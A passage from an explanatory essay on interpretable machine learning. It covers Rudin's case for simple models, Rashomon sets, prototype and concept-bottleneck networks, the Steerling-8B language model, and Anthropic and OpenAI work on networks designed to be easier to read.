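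On the Broward County data, the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The rules are free, while COMPAS requires an expensive licence. This is an excellent reason not to buy COMPAS, but it supports premise 5 less than it seems to, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated and no machine-learning algorithm produced it. A proper test would compare short models with the most accurate complex ones. Rudin cites studies that did this for several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime, and they found the two kinds of model about equally accurate.

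Rudin has a closer parallel to the loan case, a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. She and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each entry on the form and adds these up. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes on FICO's data, and the team's model won a prize.

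Readable models can even end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could criticise the simple models, and their comments exposed mistakes in the data, some of which dated from the 1880s. Correcting them helped much more than changing the algorithm.

### Why noise helps simple models

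Rudin's favourable examples come largely from her own projects, so it would help to know why simple models do so well and when to expect it. She attributes their success to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot account for. For example, whether a defendant is arrested within two years depends partly on things no form records, such as whether he finds a job next spring.

Take two invented models, a complex one that is wrong 10% of the time and a simple one that is wrong 13% of the time. Now suppose that chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. A model with error rate $e$ will then have the error rate

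$$e' = 0.8\,e + 0.2\,(1-e)$$

because it is now also wrong whenever chance reverses an outcome that it would have predicted correctly. The complex model's error rises to 26% and the simple model's to 27.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. The errors also become harder to measure. If an analyst tests the complex model on 500 people, the result will typically be off by about 1.3 points without the noise and 2.0 points with it. She could easily fail to see which model is better.

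Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, turned this idea into a four-step argument. They prove that random reversals increase the variance of a model's errors. Higher variance makes models generalise worse, because a complex model fits accidents in its training data that do not recur. An analyst who tests her models on held-out data will notice this and switch to simpler ones. On four real datasets, the decision trees selected by such tests became shallower as the researchers added noise. Finally, they argue that a larger share of the models in a simple class are good, which makes a good one easier to find.

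That step uses the Rashomon set. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, let $L(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the data and $f^*$ the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good:

$$R(\theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \theta \,\}$$

If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

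Why should a large Rashomon set contain a simple model? Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, begin with an artificial case. Imagine a class of 100,000 models, of which 526 are simple, and suppose that the simple ones are scattered through the class at random. If 1% of all the models are good, the chance that at least one simple model is good is about

$$1 - 0.99^{526} \approx 0.995$$

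If only 0.1% are good, the chance falls to about 41%.

Real simple models are not a random sample, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result under more realistic conditions. It requires that a small change in a model's predictions change its measured error only slightly, and that every good complex model have a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a Rashomon set with room for many well-separated models contains at least that many simple ones. If the second condition fails, the simple models may all perform badly. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. As a rough guide, Rudin and colleagues recommend running several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth looking for a simple model.

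The argument is weakest where it compares simple and complex classes. The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best model in their own class. A class of models that all guessed at random would have a ratio of 1, though none would be useful. So the claim that simple models match complex ones rests on the third step, where the analyst finds that they do at least as well on held-out data. Semenova and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, shallower trees have higher ratios, and they find the same pattern in trees and linear models across 19 datasets. They acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than theorems do.

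Rudin goes further than these results when she writes that complex neural networks have made no impact on many noisy problems "because they can't". The effect of noise also depends on the amount of data. With five million people instead of 500, the analyst's measurement would typically be off by only 0.02 points, and a gap of 1.8 points would be obvious. Noise therefore favours simple models most when data are limited, as they are in a single county's court records.

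None of this guarantees that a scorecard will be as accurate as a bank's network, but the bank can build one and compare the two. Rudin's weaker policy proposal would require roughly that, and it seems quite reasonable for data in tables.

### Birds that look like other birds

The argument from noise has an exception. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a complicated function that determines every outcome without noise. Rudin puts most image recognition in this category, because whether a picture contains a chair isn't random. She accepts that very complex networks dominate there. Rules about pixels won't work, so an interpretable image model has to take some other form.

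*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network that classifies pictures of 200 bird species by comparing parts of each picture with parts of the images it was trained on. The idea came from the way people explain what they see. A birdwatcher, for example, might say that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's.

An ordinary deep network first turns the picture into a grid of seven by seven patches, each described by a list of numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of the same length. It measures the distance $d$ between each prototype and each patch and converts it into a similarity score:

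$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the similarity score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the model uses only the most similar patch. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

In one example, part of a picture had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head, while the best match for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head was 1.447. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the others. With only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would score 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

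People can't visualize a prototype that is a list of numbers, so during training the method replaces each prototype with the list for the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. The user can then see the matching part of the new picture next to the training image it supposedly resembles. Rudin stresses that these comparisons are what the network actually computes, so the explanation isn't post-hoc.

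Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of the same network without the prototypes. They had to combine several ProtoPNets to equal some of the best image classifiers. A single ProtoPNet already has 2,000 prototypes, and a combination of three would have 6,000, so combining them to gain accuracy makes the model harder to read.

### When the resemblance is not what a person sees

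A user who sees two bird heads side by side will assume that the network matched them because they look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on three ProtoPNets and found that a network can match image patches that look different to people and fail to match patches that look alike.

In their first experiment, they altered small areas of a picture so that a prototype of a bird's head would match some other part of it. They changed brightness by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice. In one case the network matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received before the change. The network still identified the right species in every altered picture, so a user who checked only the answers would not have noticed anything wrong.

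Their second experiment involved no deliberate attack. They compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely see. When they tested the networks on compressed pictures of those species, the prototypes matched sensible parts of the birds, but the similarity scores dropped sharply on the uncompressed originals, even though the pictures looked the same to a person. The networks had learned to use the compression marks as evidence of the species, and the side-by-side pictures did not show this.

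The second experiment is more worrying for a hospital. If most of its cancer images came from one clinic and most of its healthy images from another, a prototype network could learn the difference between the clinics' equipment. The radiologist would see a patch of tissue beside a similar patch from an earlier cancer and conclude that the network was responding to the tissue. This problem is similar to that of the network that relied on the word "portable", but it is harder to spot because the network does use that patch and the marks left by the equipment are nearly invisible.

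ProtoPNet's explanation is faithful in one sense, since the similarity scores are real steps in the computation. But the deep network that produces the lists of numbers is still a black box, and users have to guess what a high similarity means. Premise 3 therefore applies to a model designed to be interpretable, because the explanation is true but leaves out why the two patches count as similar.

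Hoffmann and colleagues found two partial repairs: training the network on pictures altered to mislead it, and adding more varied versions of the training images. Both made the matches more robust but reduced the network's accuracy. This is a problem for premise 5, because a prototype network may match a black box's accuracy only if its resemblances don't have to be ones a person would recognise. However, the evidence is limited to one design and one set of bird pictures, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

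Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg warned in 2020 that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing, just like the claim that a post-hoc explanation is faithful. Their example was attention in language models, which some researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. A three-rule list is trivial to test because anyone can apply the rules by hand. For a prototype network, researchers have to change the input or the internal parts and see whether the explanation still holds, as they do when they test a circuit.

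### From Mirai to AsymMirai

Rudin's group has also started from an existing black box and tried to find out what it relies on. Donnelly and colleagues came across their main clue while running Mirai on public datasets that contained images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they supplied a mirror image of the available one. Mirai then rated every patient low risk. When they mirrored one side in complete examinations, Mirai again gave low scores, even to women with lesions that needed attention. Evidently Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts.

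AsymMirai uses only differences between the two breasts. The front end it shares with Mirai turns each of four X-ray views, two of each breast, into a grid of features. Mirai then sends these features to a transformer that can combine them in almost any way. AsymMirai instead subtracts the features of one breast from those at the matching place in the other. It finds the area with the largest difference in each pair of views and averages the two differences to get the risk score. A radiologist can see the chosen area as a box on the mammogram.

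Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Cancer within | Patients | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

AsymMirai's developers describe its performance as similar to Mirai's, which is generous. The gap is statistically significant in all three rows. Over five years, Mirai would rank 71 of 100 such pairs correctly and AsymMirai 66. Guessing would get 50 right, so AsymMirai keeps about three quarters of Mirai's advantage over chance. That is impressive for a model built on a single idea, but AsymMirai is still less accurate, so a hospital could choose Mirai under Rudin's stronger proposal.

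The hospital might still prefer AsymMirai because radiologists can catch some of its mistakes. AsymMirai gave one woman with breast implants a moderate score because an implant was missing from one of the four images, which made her breasts look more different than they were. A radiologist who saw the box could disregard the score. Mirai correctly gave her a low score, but both models misjudged two other women, one of them because of poor positioning, and Mirai's scores alone gave no sign of the problem.

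The box also helped to show when AsymMirai was reliable. Its three-year AUC was 0.92 among 183 patients for whom it had highlighted nearly the same place in successive examinations. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the group was small and few of the women in it developed cancer. In the corresponding five-year group, only five of the 59 patients did.

The front end remains a black box, and its faults carry over to AsymMirai. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.73 for white patients and 0.63 for African American patients, and Mirai had a similar gap. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the data used to train Mirai's front end, only 3.75% of which came from African American patients. Looking at the boxes would not reveal this kind of fault.

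Mammography also doesn't fit neatly into either of Rudin's categories, noisy and non-noisy problems. Whether a woman will develop cancer in four years is highly uncertain, as in the noisy problems, but the input is an image, which requires a deep network to process. That may be why a very simple last stage could do so well while the deep network before it was still needed.

### Reverse engineering as a route to simpler models

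AsymMirai is only a partial explanation of Mirai. The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. When the scores disagree, Donnelly and colleagues can conclude only that Mirai's score doesn't depend on asymmetry alone. The mirror test shows that Mirai needs some difference between the breasts to give a high score, but Mirai may not use that difference the way AsymMirai does. By the standards of circuit research, this is weak evidence about the steps inside Mirai, because it came from changing the inputs rather than examining the weights.

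But AsymMirai can be useful without being a correct account of Mirai. Suppose the group had been wrong, and Mirai gave mirrored images low scores only because they were unlike any it had seen in training. AsymMirai would still compute its own score from asymmetry, and a radiologist could still see where the asymmetry was. If asymmetry had been useless for predicting cancer, the AUC would have been close to 0.5 and the researchers would have dropped the idea. So when people use an explanation to build a new model, an error in the explanation shows up as poor accuracy, which is much easier to measure than faithfulness. This avoids most of the trouble with premises 1 and 2.

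Mechanistic interpretability could be a very useful source of ideas for simpler models. Mirai's five-point AUC advantage over AsymMirai presumably comes from something that its transformer does and AsymMirai does not. If researchers identified it, they might be able to add it to AsymMirai as a second readable step. They might also find hundreds of small effects with no short description, in which case keeping the model readable would mean accepting the lower AUC.

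This approach uses the black box as a stage in research, which Rudin has always accepted. It also depends on the black box more than a rule list does. Other researchers had used asymmetry to predict breast cancer as early as 2013, but with features designed by hand. Mirai contributed a front end that had already learned which differences were worth measuring.

### Language models

Rudin also counts language among the non-noisy problems. That is fair for a task such as identifying which language a sentence is in. But a language model learns to predict the next token, and many different words could follow most sentences, so by her definition this task is very noisy. Complex models still do better at it than simple ones, because there is so much training text that noise hardly hides the differences between models, and because nobody knows a class of simple models that comes close to the complex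 ones. The theorem of Semenova, Rudin and Parr requires such a class, so its condition is not met here.

Rudin does not claim that premise 5 holds here. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, published in August 2026, she said that nobody can yet build an interpretable large language model, since "we don't know what interpretability means for them". That problem has to be solved before anyone can compare accuracy. For a rule list, Rudin wanted few rules, so she could add a penalty for extra rules to the objective. Nobody can yet write the corresponding term for a language model, although some groups have begun building models around human concepts.

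Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, made the same concession at the ICML conference that year, although they still prefer interpretable models "when feasible". In 2018 Rudin had written that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her applications were in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and mostly involved data in tables.

Without premise 5, the rest of her argument gives a company reasons to distrust explanations of its language model but no better model to use instead. Her stronger policy proposal would not prohibit the language model. The company could avoid using language models for serious decisions, which is sometimes the right choice. Otherwise it has to rely on testing the model's behaviour and on whatever researchers can learn from its internals.

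The limit depends more on the task than on the type of model. If the bank gave its 40-entry loan form to a language model, premise 5 would fully apply, since a scorecard might do the same job. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes has no such alternative. Rudin accepts black boxes where a person can correct the result, such as software that outlines organs in a scan for a doctor to adjust. A doctor can also check a summary of two pages of notes, but she would have to read ten years of notes to find what is missing from a summary of them.

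## Language models designed around human concepts

The groups that build language models around human concepts took the idea from image recognition. A dermatologist may look for streaks or dots in a mole before deciding whether it is a melanoma, and a network with a concept bottleneck likewise identifies such signs before making its prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a version in which detectors estimate from a photograph how likely each sign is to be present, and a separate model then predicts melanoma from those estimates alone. If a detector misses the dots, the doctor can correct its estimate and see how the prediction changes.

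Koh and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that such networks could be about as accurate as ordinary ones. Training them requires images labeled with the concepts as well as the diagnosis. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also describes several ways to turn one layer of an existing network into a bottleneck.

A strict bottleneck discards anything that is not on its list of concepts. If a mole's colour helps to predict melanoma but nobody listed colour, the final model can't use it. Gao and colleagues explain that researchers added a side channel to recover the lost accuracy. This channel lets unnamed information bypass the concepts, which makes corrections less reliable. If it also carries information about the dots, correcting the dot detector changes only part of what the final model receives about them.

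A language model built around named concepts needs a side channel even more than a model that assesses moles, because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. CB-LLM, a language model that Gao and colleagues describe, has a side channel that its developers trained to contain as little as possible about the named concepts. Backpack models don't use a list of concepts. They give each word several fixed vectors for its different senses, and make predictions from a weighted sum of the sense vectors for the words in the text. People can inspect these vectors, but a transformer still sets the weights.

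### Concept leakage

A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests. Detectors usually output a probability, not a yes or no. Suppose a streak detector gives 0.90 for streaks in photographs from one clinic and 0.95 for those from another. A doctor would read both as "streaks", but the final model could use the difference to tell the clinics apart. Researchers call this concept leakage.

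In the usual design, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), each concept has its own internal variable, trained to predict that concept. The variable can also hold other information, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied post-hoc methods to bottleneck models and found that the models' concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Those methods have faults, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to test a concept before trusting its name.

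### Labelling the training text

The most ambitious language model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it.

They found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so they made one from their own training text. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them about a paragraph long, and had a language model tag each passage with short phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and discarded incoherent groups. A language model then named the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries, nearly all of them topics, with about 80 for tone. A smaller model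 applied the list to the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

The labels apply to whole passages, so they don't show which words express a concept. Training therefore uses an estimate of the chance that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If the concept has a probability of 0.5 at each of two tokens, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training raises this estimate for passages with the label and lowers it for passages without it.

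### How concepts add up to a score

The transformer layers of a language model end with a list of numbers, $h$, for each token. An ordinary model uses $h$ directly to score every token that could appear in the text. Steerling first rewrites it as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model has learned for it. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which serve as a side channel. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part that the concepts don't capture. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each token.

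The last step multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ for each possible token $y$. That step is linear, so the score splits into the same parts:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Take an invented case in which the model is completing "The doctor treated the infection with", and "penicillin" gets a score of 5.0.

| Part of the score | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
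|---|---|---|---|
| "Bacterial infections" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "Drug resistance" | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Residual | | | 1.1 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

Switching off "bacterial infections" would lower the score to 1.4. If "surgery" then had a score of 2.0, the model would prefer it.

The residual guarantees that the decomposition is exact, as the error nodes do in circuit tracing, so the parts would add up to 5.0 even if the concept directions were random. The prediction for switching off a concept assumes that the residual stays the same. If we recalculated the residual after the change, it would grow by 3.6 and the score would still be 5.0.

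Steerling differs from an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder attached in how it was trained. Madsen and colleagues trained the named concepts on the labels and the unnamed ones to capture what the named ones left out. They also dropped the residual at random during training so that the model would not depend on it.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues propose an answer to Rudin's question of what interpretability means for a large language model. They call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

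- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone intervenes.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the interventions that the explanation relies on.
- Interpretation: the descriptions people read are accurate descriptions of the variables.
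- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

They argue that methods applied after training can't guarantee these conditions, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, which violates agreement. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild activations well from features that play no causal role. Methods such as SHAP replace part of the input with a blank. If training never included such blanks, the output may reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the missing part is, which violates validity.

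This resembles Chen and colleagues' objection to looking for concepts in an ordinary network's activations. It has the same limit, since Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle.

Steerling's design doesn't guarantee all five conditions either. It guarantees nativeness and agreement for changes made at the concept layer. The accuracy of the names and the coverage of the concepts depend on how training turns out, so the team has to measure both afterwards, much as a circuit researcher would.

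For validity, the team relied on Steerling being a diffusion model, an unusual kind of language model that learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. Masking a word to test whether it mattered therefore gives the model a kind of input it saw in training.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed training models so that people can check explanations of them. If an explanation correctly names the most important words, removing those words should change the output a lot. Training on text with missing words makes this a fair test, and it worked with existing models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their design. The proposal is more modest than Steerling's because it doesn't require any part of the model to be readable. It also lets people search for the explanation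 that scores best on the test.

Steerling's own scores for input words depart from this test by averaging the model's sensitivity at points between the mask and the actual word. The model was trained on masks and words but not on blends of the two, so these scores are less certain to be valid than the results of simply masking a word.

### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues trained a range of smaller models with and without the concept layer to find out whether it makes a model weaker. In ordinary next-token models, ten times as much compute reduced the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. In diffusion models, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. They conclude that the concept layer weakens a model slightly, by an amount that does not grow with scale.

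The team acknowledges that the faster improvement is partly an artefact. The list of concepts stays the same length whatever the model's size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling's. This puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models get larger. The curves for models with concepts are also based on compute budgets that differ by a factor of only about 30, and Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. Its loss was 2.72, a little worse than the 2.61 that the best-fitting curve predicted. The small gap is encouraging, but a more direct test would be to train a second eight-billion-weight model on the same data without concepts.

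The team instead compared Steerling with other organisations' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average benchmark scores before and after training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
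| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about six points below the average of the other models, which fits the team's description of it as within roughly 10% of them. After instruction training, the gap is about twelve points. LLaDA is perhaps the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it scores well above Steerling in both columns.

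We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the concepts, since the other models had more compute and different data. Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling's early weaknesses to masking too much text late in training and including too little mathematics and code. They corrected both in a later stage, and scores improved on every benchmark they report for that stage. So Steerling shows that a language model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but not that the layer barely reduces performance. Premise 5 would require a model about as good as the black box a company would otherwise use, and Steerling isn't close to the best of those black boxes.

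### How much goes through named concepts

On held-out text, the concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a score, and the residual for the rest. After instruction training, the concepts' share rose to 89.3%. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they are a poor measure of how much of a prediction people can read. In the penicillin example, concepts would account for 78% by the same measure, but named concepts account for only 62%. An unnamed concept has a direction and an activation, but somebody still has to work out what it represents, as with a feature of a sparse autoencoder.

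The residual is also harder to do without than its share suggests. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks. But when the team trained a smaller model without a residual, its accuracy on a common-sense test levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with one. This loss of accuracy is an old problem with strict bottlenecks, and it arose even with more than 130,000 concepts.

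The team tested the names of the concepts with people. First, nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but not the label itself. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and none in 17%, and the rest were borderline. Then eight annotators rated possible names for 34 of these lists from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts.

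This is good evidence that most of the names describe something real in the training text, but it is not evidence about Steerling, because the annotators judged only the labels, not the model's internal variables. To assess those variables, the team had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit and 3 means that a significant number do not.

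Even a perfect rating would not rule out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable that represents "sports" but also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the variable's name would still mislead. If a bank used such a model, it could truthfully cite a concept called "part-time work" in a refusal letter even though information about the applicant's sex had lowered the score. Premise 2 applies here in a new form, because the explanation gives the wrong reason despite correct arithmetic.

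The team tried to limit leakage by often replacing the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during training. In a smaller model, when they phased this out early, the concept directions matched their names much less well, with a rating of about 2.6 instead of 3.7. For Steerling, they kept the labels for half of the cases until late in training, and the rating held up after they removed them. But the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more after instruction training, which made it harder to tell which of them contributed to a prediction.

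### The layers before the concepts

Steerling's concept layer comes after 32 transformer layers that nobody designed to be readable. A user can see that "bacterial infections" raised the score of "penicillin", but not how the model got from the prompt to "bacterial infections". Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". They had warned in 2024 that designers of interpretable models often constrain only one part of the network and leave the rest a black box, and this warning applies to Steerling too.

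Steerling's named concepts explain very little about some of its answers. Suppose that it completed "36+59=" with "95". A named concept such as "arithmetic" might raise the scores of numbers in general, but it would hardly explain why 95 scored higher than 94. The difference would probably come from unnamed concepts, the residual, or information that had leaked into the named concepts. None of these would show how the earlier layers had added the numbers, whereas circuit tracing revealed at least an outline of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition.

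The team's attempts to steer the model also show how little the concept layer reveals about earlier layers. To make Steerling write about a concept, the team added that concept's direction to the activations of earlier layers as well. At the end of the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in response, however strongly the team added them. Extra training on this task raised the average rating for how clearly the text expressed the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. The model evidently had to learn to respond in earlier layers to a direction it already used at the end of the network.

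Steerling therefore only partly meets Rudin's definition, because people can follow only the last step. Even an account of that step would have to be shortened, as with the loan applicant's circuit, because a 300-token answer with up to 160 concepts per token could involve 48,000 contributions. The concepts count as an intrinsic part of the model under the computation-path test, but that test doesn't require the rest of the path to be readable.

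Mechanistic researchers could still trace how Steerling's earlier layers activate a named concept, work out what the unnamed concepts represent, and look for leakage by changing gender in the input and checking whether the activation of "sports" changes. Some of this would be easier than in an ordinary network, where researchers have to find a feature before they can explain what activates it. In Steerling, they would start with a labelled variable and could test whether the label was right.

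## Networks that mechanistic researchers build to be easier to read

Steerling's developers decided in advance which concepts the model should have. Mechanistic researchers who build their own networks usually let training determine the features, and change the network to make those features easier to find afterwards. But if people can understand how a network works, it's fair to ask why they didn't build it that way from the start.

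### The car and the elephant

In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) compared designing an interpretable system to repairing a broken car, and mechanistic interpretability to studying a healthy elephant in the hope of making it safe. Krueger argued that if highly capable systems could be interpretable without losing much performance, they would have to work by principles simple enough for people to recognise. In that case, it may be easier to design a system around such principles than to extract them from a trained network.

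John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that people don't yet know the principles of building an intelligent system, and that they study existing networks to learn them. Krueger answered that this makes interpretability much harder, because researchers would have to use its tools to discover those principles. Researchers also usually give a different reason for their work, which is to catch a model doing something bad, such as deceiving people.

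Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that nobody could build by hand a system that does what GPT-3 does, whereas trained networks already work. Neel Nanda added that people might understand every piece of a network and still be unable to assemble the pieces, because the pieces could have too many subtle connections between them. Krueger doubted that assembling the pieces is clearly harder than extracting them, and thought it best to do some of both.

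Nanda's own addition network is evidence for both sides. Few people would have thought of adding whole numbers with sines and cosines, but researchers could follow the method once they had found it. However, nobody needs the network, since one line of code does the same job. LawrenceC conceded that the field had not yet extracted from a large network any algorithm that people couldn't have written more easily themselves.

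Ryan Greenblatt replied that Krueger's argument is about understanding a whole system, and that researchers might get some evidence that a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger suspected that they would need to know such things.

In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, Krueger wrote that competitiveness favours reverse engineering and safety favours engineering. A company that can sell a capable black box today has little reason to wait for a readable system that doesn't exist. This explains well why companies choose black boxes, but it hardly shows that they are right to do so.

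One compromise is to train a network in the usual way but give it a structure that is easier to reverse engineer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) are cautious about this because past attempts produced models that could not compete with ordinary ones, superposition can return, and somebody still has to interpret the parts.

### Softmax linear units

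An early attempt at Anthropic ran into some of these problems. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Normally this function looks at one neuron at a time. In their version, the neurons of a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If one of four neurons receives an input of 4 and the others receive 0, the first neuron's activation is about 3.8. If all four receive 1, each has an activation of only 0.25. Spreading a feature over many neurons therefore produces a much weaker signal than representing it with a single neuron.

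The change alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers then added a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard overall size. With this step, models with up to about 50 billion weights performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To test readability, evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons without knowing which kind of model it came from. They looked at passages that strongly activated the neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary design and 60% in the design meant to be easier to read. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the new design raised the share only from 33% to 42%.

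The normalisation step seems to have undone part of the change. A signal spread thinly over many neurons is weak before the rescaling, but if nothing stronger is present, the rescaling makes it strong again. One of the researchers sorted around a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After the rescaling, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was not blind, but the result fits the theory that other features were hidden in small activations. Someone who looked only at the readable activations could easily think they had seen all the features.

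Elhage and colleagues also later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. They meant the design to make reverse engineering easier and had never claimed that it made a model immediately interpretable, so researchers still had to find the explanation after training. The design may also have been less necessary than it seemed in 2022, if Cammarata is right about the neurons of ordinary models.

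### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constraining the connections between neurons as well as the neurons' activations. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel of the residual stream (each channel is one number in the stream's list). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron has just a few connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use too many of the network's limited connections.

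The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping every weight and gradually reduces the number, usually over the first half of training. The team also mildly limits activations, allowing about a quarter of them to be non-zero at each point.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The search ablates parts of the network by fixing their activations at their average over the training text. It keeps the set of parts that minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for size. CORELS makes much the same trade-off for rule lists. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right completion.

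The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predict text equally well. In the reverse test, the team removed only the circuit, and the model did much worse on the task.

### How one model closes a string

Text in Python code can be enclosed in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One of the sparse models predicts the correct closing mark using a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a single neuron or channel.

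Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind it is.

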